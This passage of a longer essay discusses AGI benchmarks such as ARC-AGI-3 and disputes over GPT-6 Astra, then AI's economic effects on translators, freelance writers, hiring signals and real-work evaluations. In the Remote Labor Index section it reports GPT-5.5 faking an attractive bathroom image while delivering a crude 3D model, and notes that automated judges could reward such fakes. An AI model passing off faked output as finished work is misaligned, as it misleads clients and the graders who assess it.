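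Models did very badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models of spring 2026. The foundation reviewed 160 replays and the models' reasoning, and found cases where a model abandoned a correct idea or kept a wrong one. In one common failure, "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model was right about what an action did but wrong about how the game worked. This failure resembles that of the network that predicted orbits without Newton's law.

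### Astra's two scores

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions and 99.9% under different ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the pieces.

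The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task. The standard harness preserves only the notes Astra writes from one request to the next. The other harness, called a Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
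| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The figures for the three later models come mostly from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% is from ARC Prize's results page and is presumably also an adapter score. If so, Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in one column and lower in the other.

The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months. She also found that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best score without the adapter.

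Her headline goes too far, though. The adapter contains no information about the games and only gives Astra back its earlier reasoning. OpenAI had noticed the same problem with Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model had got past the first level without doing so. The standard score is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same minimal set-up, but the adapter score is closer to what a customer would get from the whole system.

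Some harnesses contribute more than memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with this harness, although the researchers reran the games that had gone badly, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Part of the credit belongs to the people who supplied the method, but nobody had to retrain the model, which suggests that Sol already had most of the necessary ability in July.

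### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. According to AGI Society, ARC Prize warns against treating mastery of its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark as proof of AGI. The benchmark's games leave out language and specialist knowledge, so mastering them can't show that a system would learn every skill a human can, such as calming an angry customer or running a laboratory.

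Results on the earlier versions are a good reason to take the warning seriously. ARC Prize's results page lists Sol at 97.5% on the first version and 92.5% on the second, but 7.8% on the third. Anyone who took the first two scores as proof of a general ability to handle new problems would have expected a much higher score on the third version's games. Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard. That model is less than a two-thousandth of the size of GPT-3, so considerable success on such puzzles seems possible without anything like general intelligence.

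The foundation meant the test to show when AGI has not been reached. Push to Talk quotes the reasoning that while nobody has solved the benchmark, "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI". Even that is doubtful after Sol, whose low score was due in large part to the software around it. A benchmark may remain unsolved because a small piece of the system is missing.

ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to release in early 2027. Faisal says it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas and not just apply known ones. According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet has brought forward his forecast for AGI and says progress has been twice as fast as he expected.

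### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch of Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about history, like saying the first smartphone began the smartphone era although it lacked most of the features phones have now. Brockman was less guarded in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said "AGI has arrived".

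AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Their statements need a definition that rewards breadth and high scores without requiring a system to do most jobs better than people. Agüera y Arcas's definition would make the statements true but several years late, since he thinks AGI came with the first large language models. The definition in OpenAI's charter would be hard to meet on the published evidence. Besides the 41.4% on AutomationBench, Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating ordinary software. These percentages can't be compared directly, and they don't show how a person would have done. GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from paid occupations, would have been the obvious test to cite, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and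 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on it.

The society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and found that many had never been tried on it. Some require a body, such as the suggestion by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Others, such as Nils Nilsson's employment test, measure whether a machine can do the jobs that people are paid to do. The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came out within days of the announcements, but a stronger internal model had found it, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. If that proof counts as evidence of AGI, it is evidence about OpenAI's systems combined.

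Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomed its use of explicit symbolic models, which he had recommended for nearly a decade. But he did not accept that success on ARC-AGI proved AGI. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

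Marcus has stated what would change his mind. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on ten tasks, and they regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality. In September, Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of them. Some are close to what models now do, such as learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, or turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. But three of the tasks are to produce a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that did the other seven would still need to do at least one of these, which hardly anyone could. Passing Marcus's test would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, but an AI could fail it and still be as capable as most people.

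Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This counts against Astra being AGI only if the definition includes originality. That is a demanding standard, since managers often hire people to do work the managers could do themselves.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power on simple queries. His objection relies on Chollet's definition and on counting everything the system learned before the test. Astra was more efficient than most people if one counts only the moves it made in each game, but far less efficient if one also counts the text it had read, which would take a person many thousands of years. People also start the games with a brain shaped by evolution and years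 of handling objects, and nobody knows how much text that is equivalent to.

### Learning on the job

Critics also object that a language model does not learn on the job as a new employee does. The numbers adjusted during its training normally stay fixed afterwards, so whatever it works out in one conversation is lost unless other software saves it. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory on the scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues.

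*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that play the ARC-AGI-3 games using a relatively small open model. An agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files, which it can consult when the early part of the game no longer fits in the text it can process at once. Frieder did not train the model on the test games. The system ran on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, so an agent can pick up a new skill by keeping good notes.

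Whether that counts as learning on the job depends on how long the job lasts and how much of the knowledge it requires can be written down. A game in ARC-AGI-3 has a few levels and fixed rules, and in the standard set-up a model's notes only have to last until the game ends. A bookkeeper learns over months which clients round their figures, which ones forget receipts and when a small discrepancy is worth a phone call. An agent could save a note about each of these, but after a year it would have thousands of notes, some out of date, and would have to find the right one at the right moment.

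## Economic disruption without a mind or general intelligence

An agent with a year's worth of muddled notes may still keep a firm's books more cheaply than a person does. The owner will compare the accounts and the bills, and is unlikely to ask what either bookkeeper understands. People who think the debate about machine minds is irrelevant to the economy rely on an argument of this kind:

1. Employers pay for outputs, such as balanced accounts or a translated contract.
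2. Machines can produce some of these outputs without understanding them.
3. If machines do this more cheaply than people, employers will switch to them, and jobs and wages will change.
4. Therefore economic disruption does not require machines that understand.

### What employers pay for

In the best-known remark in this spirit, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984) called the question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim" (*The threats to computing science*). A submarine can take its crew across the Atlantic whether or not we call its movement swimming. However, Dijkstra was complaining about confusion in his own field, not predicting what would happen to jobs. He also had a low opinion of what computers were doing to products and services.

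Some people in the industry avoid the word "think" by defining advanced AI by its effects. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. UNLEASH's *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describing AI as "a general labor substitute for humans". Under such definitions, it is nearly a tautology that advanced AI will disrupt the economy, so they are not evidence that any particular system will. They also set a much higher bar than the argument needs, since a system that could replace only proofreaders would still disrupt that occupation.

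The second premise has good support. Searle granted that a machine could give perfect answers in Chinese without understanding them, and calculators took over paid arithmetic decades ago. But the argument works only if "understanding" means conscious grasp, or whatever else Searle thought such a machine lacked. Employers have good reason to care about functional understanding, the ability to use information correctly in unfamiliar cases, because a bookkeeping agent without it will get unfamiliar accounts wrong.

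The first premise is easier to attack, because some buyers pay for judgement they can't check. A client who can't read Estonian can't tell a good Estonian translation of a contract from a fluent but bad one. A patient whose doctor advises against an operation may never learn whether it would have helped. These buyers rely on evidence about how the work was done, such as the professional's training, licence and reputation, so they might naturally ask whether a machine understood what it was doing.

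However, they would mostly be asking how often the machine is wrong. If specialists had checked ten thousand contracts it had translated and found fewer errors than in those by human translators, that record would be better evidence for the client than any theory of mind. Without such a record, or if dangerous errors are too rare to show up in it, the client may reasonably prefer a person. This is an exception to the premise, but it may not protect many jobs, because plenty of clients will accept unchecked work at a fraction of the price.

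### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Workers rarely produce just one kind of output, so economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask how a technology affects each one. The technology can displace people from some tasks and create new ones. It can also raise productivity, which makes the product cheaper and may increase demand for it.

Suppose bookkeepers spend half their week typing in invoices, and software takes over that work. A firm with ten bookkeepers can then serve its existing clients with five. If lower fees double its number of clients, the firm needs ten again. If it also starts selling monthly cash forecasts, which used to be too laborious to offer, it may need twelve. Whether bookkeepers gain or lose depends on how large these effects are.

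Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, puts most of his hope in new tasks. In an interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he gave the example of podcasts, which he said had greatly expanded demand for news. He expects less from tools that only help people do their existing work faster.

### Acemoglu's estimate and what it depends on

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) used the task model to forecast how much AI would add to productivity. He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the economy's productivity gain is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. For example, if tasks that make up 10% of all costs become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same things for 2% less.

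Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by a little over 14%:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

This is a gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year, in total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. According to Lichtenberg, Acemoglu was still forecasting a lower figure, about 0.55%, in June 2026. He thinks most research overstates the gains because it focuses on easy, well-defined tasks.

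Other inputs give very different results:

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 4.6% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the theorem is most reliable for small changes. Still, the forecast grows fifteenfold without any change in the theory. Acemoglu based his savings estimates on experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. Agents can now carry out much longer tasks, so both of his inputs are probably too low for today's systems.

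Anthropic applied the same theorem to 100,000 conversations with its model Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would take a professional with and without its help, and the average estimated time saving was 80%. If everybody in the United States adopted such systems over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and total factor productivity by about 1.1%. Over the decade, the gain in total factor productivity would be about 16 times Acemoglu's figure.

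Most of the difference comes from the size of the savings. Anthropic measured them in logarithms, so working five times as fast counts as ln 5, or 1.61. The extra labour productivity adds up to about 0.18 over ten years. If every affected task had this average saving, those tasks would account for about 11% of American wages (0.18 / 1.61), a little over twice Acemoglu's share of tasks.

The estimated saving of 80% is probably too high, because Anthropic could not see how long people spent checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation. If a one-hour task takes 12 minutes with AI, the saving is 80%, but it drops to 30% if the user then spends half an hour checking the result. Controlled trials have usually found savings between 14% and 56%, and in some cases AI made people slower. When Anthropic later allowed for tasks at which Claude fails, its estimate of the gain in annual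 labour productivity growth fell from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points.

None of these calculations includes understanding as an input. A lack of functional understanding would matter, because it would cause errors and reduce the savings. But the forecast would be the same for two machines with the same prices and the same errors, even if only one had a mind.

General ability fits the formula more clearly, because a system that can do more kinds of work affects a larger share of tasks. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that for huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI". That may be right if a single system has to do everything, but many narrow systems together could also cover a large share of tasks.

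A small gain in productivity across the economy can also come with a great deal of disruption. Suppose an occupation accounts for one thousandth of all costs, and a machine does its work for half the price. Total productivity rises by only 0.05%, but everyone in the occupation may have to find other work.

Early data on the forecast are mixed. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson puts American productivity growth in 2025 at roughly 2.7%, nearly double the ten-year average, and credits AI with much of the improvement, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. If he is right, AI has already raised productivity more in one year than Acemoglu expected it to in ten. But productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, and The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reported in March 2026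 that nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement, and cited a study in which executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week.

### So-so automation

Low productivity gains can be bad for workers, even though they sound reassuring to anyone worried about jobs. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that is just good enough to replace people and barely raises productivity.

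Suppose a clerk costs a company $5 for each customer call. If a machine can handle the call for $4.75, the company switches and the clerk loses the job. A machine that costs 50 cents per call would have the same immediate effect on the clerk, but it would save the company $4.50 per call instead of 25 cents. If the company passes the savings on in lower prices, customers can buy more from it or spend the money elsewhere, and somebody has to supply what they buy. The $4.75 machine would give customers at most 25 cents per call to spend this way.

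The service may also get worse in ways that the company's accounts don't show. When Dijkstra tried in June to order a telephone for September, the woman taking the order objected that he would drop out of the computer after 30 days. The company may have saved a little on paperwork, but he had to order again. If a chatbot answers calls for $4.75 each but half the customers have to call twice, it may cost more overall than it saves.

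So-so automation is therefore most likely when a machine is mediocre. A useless chatbot won't replace anyone for long, while an excellent one replaces clerks but also brings large savings. Those savings may create work elsewhere, though perhaps not for the same clerks or in the same town.

### The Turing trap

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers and companies have focused too much on building machines that match people, a goal he traces to Turing's imitation game. In a passage quoted in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022), he says that as machines become better substitutes for workers, workers lose bargaining power and depend more on whoever controls the machines. When machines instead help people do new things, he says, people "retain the power to insist on a share of the value created".

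An editor whose work brings in $300 a day can ask for a good part of that if the publisher has no alternative. Once a machine does a passable job for $100, the publisher will refuse to pay her much more than $100 plus whatever her better work is worth. Suppose instead that a new tool lets her check sources in twenty languages, and her work now brings in $500 a day. The publisher can't get the extra $200 without an editor, so she can ask for a raise. (She will do less well if many other editors can use the tool equally well and are looking for work.)

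In this account, a machine's resemblance to people matters because it makes substitution easier, but the resemblance has to be in the work it does, not in its manner. The persona that helped GPT-4.5 in the Turing test, for example, would not improve its bookkeeping. Machines can also replace people without resembling them at all, as calculators did.

A more serious difficulty is that the same model can replace workers in one workplace and assist them in another. Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, executives and policymakers currently have too much incentive to automate, and he wants to redirect effort towards tools that extend what people can do. But a company that buys a tool designed to help translators can still use it to replace half of them.

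Together, the two ideas imply that a mediocre imitator can hurt workers more than a brilliant machine that complements them. A program that discovers promising drugs no chemist would have thought of gives laboratories more to test. Copywriters, however, gain nothing from a program that writes tolerable product descriptions, and they may end up with less work and lower fees because many companies never needed anything better.

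### What happened to translators

Machines began to compete with translators long before anyone credited them with general intelligence. Google Translate started in 2006, using statistics on bilingual texts to work out likely translations, and became an app in 2010. Pedro Llanos-Paredes and Carl Benedikt Frey, of Oxford University, studied 695 local labour markets across the United States and found that translators' employment did worse where people used Google Translate more.

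People might have turned to Google Translate in places where translators were already losing work for other reasons. To address this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much people use the app but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, looking for an effect where there should not have been one. The negative relationship between use of the app and translators' jobs remained. In an essay for the foundation Convoco, Frey estimates that without machine translation, about 28,000 more translator jobs would have emerged between 2010 and 2023. Employers in areas with heavy use also placed fewer job advertisements for speakers of Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese.

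These were mostly jobs that were never created, so a translator in 2015 might not have noticed anything wrong. The translation industry grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021. Google Translate was often clumsy in those years, but it didn't need to match a professional to satisfy someone who only wanted the gist of an email.

The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reported in June 2026 that language models had made things much worse for translators. Translators' share of American employment had fallen almost 20% from its peak, and their typical wages were consistently below the national average for the first time. These figures leave out freelancers, but new translation projects on major online marketplaces also fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

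The work that remains has changed too. Many agencies now have a machine translate a text and pay a freelancer to correct it. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it introduced this system. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn as much per hour. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, says thorough checking is "two or three times harder" than translating, because he has to examine both texts at once.

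Many experienced translators refuse to check machine translations, and less skilled people are replacing them. Some companies have dropped the human check because they are satisfied with the machine's output. A client who can't read the translation may have no way to tell whether it is good, but the translator has lost the job either way.

The newspaper contrasts translators with experienced software developers, who now leave much of the typing to AI and spend more time on design and working with colleagues. In translation, AI took over the part that required the most thought and left people to check the results. Both trades use much the same models, so the difference comes from which tasks AI took over and how employers reorganised the rest. Junior developers may fare worse than experienced ones, since routine coding used to make up more of their work.

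### Freelance writers after ChatGPT

Freelancers are useful to researchers because clients can stop hiring them within days, whereas a company may take years to reorganise its permanent staff. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured how the work of writers, editors and proofreaders changed after ChatGPT's release, then subtracted the change for freelancers in less exposed occupations over the same months. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown.

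Freelancers in writing-related work got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than the other freelancers. The average freelancer in the data earned about $200 a month on the site, so the loss was roughly $10 a month. Freelancers who worked with images saw almost identical declines after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney earlier in 2022. That makes it less likely that something other than AI caused the writers' losses at the end of the year.

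The real effect could be larger or smaller. The data include only people who still had an active profile in April 2023, so they omit writers who had given up and left. But if clients used the money they saved on writing to buy other services, the comparison group gained work and the gap overstates what writers lost. Hui and colleagues also couldn't see what people earned elsewhere.

Good writers were no safer than the rest, and the best may have suffered most. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the same researchers suggest that ChatGPT helped weaker freelancers produce work close to that of the best, so clients saw less reason to pay extra. If so, the same tool helped some writers and undercut others, which makes it harder to divide machines into those that help workers and those that replace them. Earnings and contracts were still falling six to eight months after the tools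 came out.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) found much larger declines in *Winners and losers of generative AI* by looking at narrower kinds of work. They sorted job postings on a leading freelance website into 116 groups of skills. In groups where ChatGPT could do the work, such as writing and translation, demand fell 20% to 50% below its expected trend, with the sharpest fall in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Overall demand on the site rose, but only for skills that ChatGPT complemented or did not affect.

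The 2% and 20% to 50% figures are compatible because Hui and colleagues counted jobs per freelancer across a broad category in the first few months, while Teutloff and colleagues counted advertisements for particular skills. Both studies concern a model that could not reliably calculate how many barrels an hour five docks can unload, so neither effect can have required general intelligence.

### When good writing stops being a signal

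Language models can also change who gets a job without doing any of the work. A well-written application used to show that the applicant could write and had taken trouble over it, which was useful to employers even if the content was dull. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that such signals separate applicants only if sending them is easier for those who have the quality the employer wants.

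Suppose a capable programmer can write a cover letter tailored to a job in ten minutes, because she quickly sees what the job involves, while a weak programmer needs an hour. If each would spend up to half an hour to improve their chance of getting the job, only the capable programmer will write the letter, and the employer can tell them apart. If a chatbot can then write equally good letters for both in ten seconds, both will send one, and the employer can no longer tell them apart by their letters, even if the letters are better than before.

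Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for one-off jobs with a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to see how long the applicant spent on it. Before language models became common, a proposal that was better tailored by one standard deviation improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted who would complete the job successfully.

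After people adopted language models, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply, and the proposals no longer predicted who would finish the job. The website introduced its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023. Among proposals written with this tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from applicants who had put in less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired programmers from the most able fifth 19% less often and those from the least able fifth 14% more often. Applicants competed on price, and able programmers tended to charge more. Employers could learn little about ability from other visible information, such as an applicant's reputation on the site, which explained only about 3% of the differences.

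Average wages fell by 5% in the simulation. Employers gained very slightly, because the lower wages more than made up for the weaker workers. Workers' gains from the market fell by 4%, and the combined gains of both sides fell by only about 1%. Good programmers bore most of the harm, although the machines in the simulation wrote no code and only imitated the surface of a good application.

Galdin and Silbert got the 19% and 14% figures from a simulation, not from actual hiring. Employers in the simulation also have no way to respond. A real employer can set a test or ask for a short call, although that is expensive for a job worth $100. Firms filling long-term jobs already interview candidates and check references, so losing the cover letter probably matters less for them.

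Schools and universities have a similar problem with coursework. In the study Sheremeta described, AI raised students' homework marks but not their exam scores. Admissions essays are at risk too. Gandil and Leuven, cited by Galdin and Silbert, found that essays were an important signal of students' quality in college admissions.

If a degree rests largely on essays written at home, employers will have less reason to trust it, even for jobs that no machine can do, because a language model could have written the essays. Supervised exams are more reliable. A language model can pass the bar exam cheaply, but that doesn't help a person taking it in a hall without a computer. Universities that replace essays with supervised exams can therefore restore some of employers' trust, though a three-hour exam won't show how well somebody works on one problem for three weeks.

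## From exam passes to paid work

Someone who accepts that machines don't need minds to take paid work can still doubt that they will take much of it. Exams don't test several abilities that most jobs require, such as getting things right every time, learning on the job, handling cases nobody prepared for and working with other people. A machine without these abilities can do only part of a job, however well it does in exams. On this view, general ability matters a great deal to the economy, even if having a mind doesn't.

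Translators and freelance writers lost work to systems that lacked general ability, so the argument can't apply to every kind of disruption. But their clients often bought work in small pieces, such as a product description or a page of subtitles, for which the missing abilities mattered little. The argument is more plausible for larger pieces of work, such as a building's drawings or a company's annual accounts, and researchers have begun to test machines on those directly.

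### Tests built from real work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations that mostly involve work at a computer, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, any files needed and a finished product. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other members of the same occupation then compared a model's product with the expert's without being told which was which.

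In the first results, on 220 tasks, graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's products as good as the expert's or better, the highest share among seven models. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 1932 on its own version of the test, the highest at the time. That score ranks models against one another and doesn't measure how often they match or beat professionals.

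Matching experts on these tasks does not show that a model can replace them. The request contains everything the model needs, so it never has to ask a client what they meant or persuade a colleague to send a file. Performance fell when Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context. Human graders also agreed only 71% of the time, so many comparisons must have been close or a matter of taste.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used whole freelance projects instead. The researchers collected 240 projects, mostly by buying finished work from freelancers. These included animated advertisements, architectural drawings, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent received the original brief and files, and three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

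The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which would have earned it $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many failures were basic. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of the required eight minutes, and another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Nearly 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

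Astra therefore failed on nearly four out of five freelance projects, although it had scored 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems. This doesn't show that Astra is less general than any one person, since the projects cover 23 kinds of work, a specialist did each one, and a brilliant mathematician would probably fail on most of them too. But a near-perfect score in one difficult subject is weak evidence of how well an AI will do the rest of the work people pay for, even within computing. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software engineering index.

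Part of the reason is probably that a program can check a mathematical answer more easily than a bathroom design. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and had no textures. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. Developers who used such an automated judge to train models on design work would sometimes reward fakes.

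The success rate also affects whether an agent is worth trying at all. Suppose a client gives a $200 project to an agent first and hires a freelancer only if the agent fails. At a success rate of 15.8%, the client saves an average of about $32 in freelancers' fees, so trying the agent saves money overall only if running it and inspecting its work cost less than that. The center set a limit of $150 per project for Fable 5. At a success rate of 41.3%, the break-even cost rises to about $83.

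The newest models still fail harder tests most of the time. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 deliberately difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, though safety filters that block some work in biology and cybersecurity lowered both scores. These low scores may not last. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for its employees.

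### Twenty steps in a row

Simple arithmetic explains how a machine can do very well on exam questions and still fail at most jobs. Suppose a job has 20 steps, all of them must succeed, and a failure at one step doesn't make a failure at another more likely. The chance of finishing the job is then the chance of success at one step, multiplied by itself 20 times:

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing the job |
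|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Examiners add up the marks, so a wrong answer loses only one mark and 95% is an excellent score. In bookkeeping, one wrong step can make the whole tax return wrong, so a bookkeeper who gets 95% of the steps right may send the tax office a wrong return most years.

Small improvements on each step can therefore greatly increase the share of projects an agent finishes. If every project in the Remote Labor Index had 20 such steps, an agent would need to succeed at about 83% of steps to finish 2.5% of projects, and at just under 96% to finish 41.3%. A manager who looked only at finished projects would see a useless tool become useful within about a year, although its success rate on each step had risen much less.

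The arithmetic is too pessimistic for workers who correct their mistakes. If an agent corrects four out of every five errors, its failure rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and its chance of finishing the job rises from 36% to 82%. The Center for AI Safety applied this idea by having a second agent criticise the first one's work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. This improved the results, because agents working alone tended to rate their own work too highly.

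A bigger problem for the calculation is that the models' success rates in the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. They should have fallen if each extra hour of work added more steps with the same risk. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Models could finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

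A machine that is perfect at 19 steps of a 20-step task and succeeds only 36% of the time at the other will complete the task about as often as one that is 95% reliable at every step. But the two need different remedies. The first machine needs to improve only at the weak step, and an employer could make it useful straight away by giving that step to a person.

### O-rings and weak links

That remaining step is a bottleneck task, which limits the whole job however cheap or reliable the other parts become. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of production around this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. He multiplied the quality of all the tasks together, so in his model a single bad one can ruin an otherwise excellent product.

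In this model, better machines can raise the value of human skill at the bottleneck tasks, until the machines can do those tasks as well. Suppose a finished job is worth $1,000, machines do 19 steps and a person does the last one. A careful worker succeeds 99% of the time and a careless one 90%. If the machines are 95% reliable at each step, all 19 steps succeed only 38% of the time, and hiring the careful worker instead of the careless one adds about $34 to the average value of a job. If the machines are 99.9% reliable, the careful worker adds about $88, because a careless worker's mistake is more likely to ruin a job that was otherwise sound.

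Charles Jones' "weak link" model of 2011 is less severe. A weak part holds back the strong ones without reducing the total to nothing. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, use a simple version, in which a worker's output depends on the harmonic mean of two skills:

competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A worker who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8, although the ordinary average of the two scores is 5. Raising the coding score from 9 to 90 lifts competence only to about 2, while raising the writing score from 1 to 2 lifts it to almost 3.3. If AI developers mostly improve what their models already do best, exam scores could keep rising with little effect on output.

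Both models support the view that missing abilities limit AI's economic effect, but only for work whose parts depend this strongly on one another. If AI writes 450 of a shop's 500 product descriptions well, the shop can use those and rewrite the rest. Employers can also remove a bottleneck by lowering their standards, as some companies did when they stopped paying people to check machine translations.

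### If machines could do every bottleneck task

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025), who developed the idea of so-so automation with Daron Acemoglu, works out what would happen if no such limits remained. He defines AGI as the ability to do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, with enough computing power, and assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit.

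Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, which might include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. Supplementary work, which could include crafts and hospitality, can stay fixed in quantity while everything else grows. He shows that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Suppose only people could produce food. Its price would rise as the rest of the economy grew, until it was worth using computing power to produce more. But the economy may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

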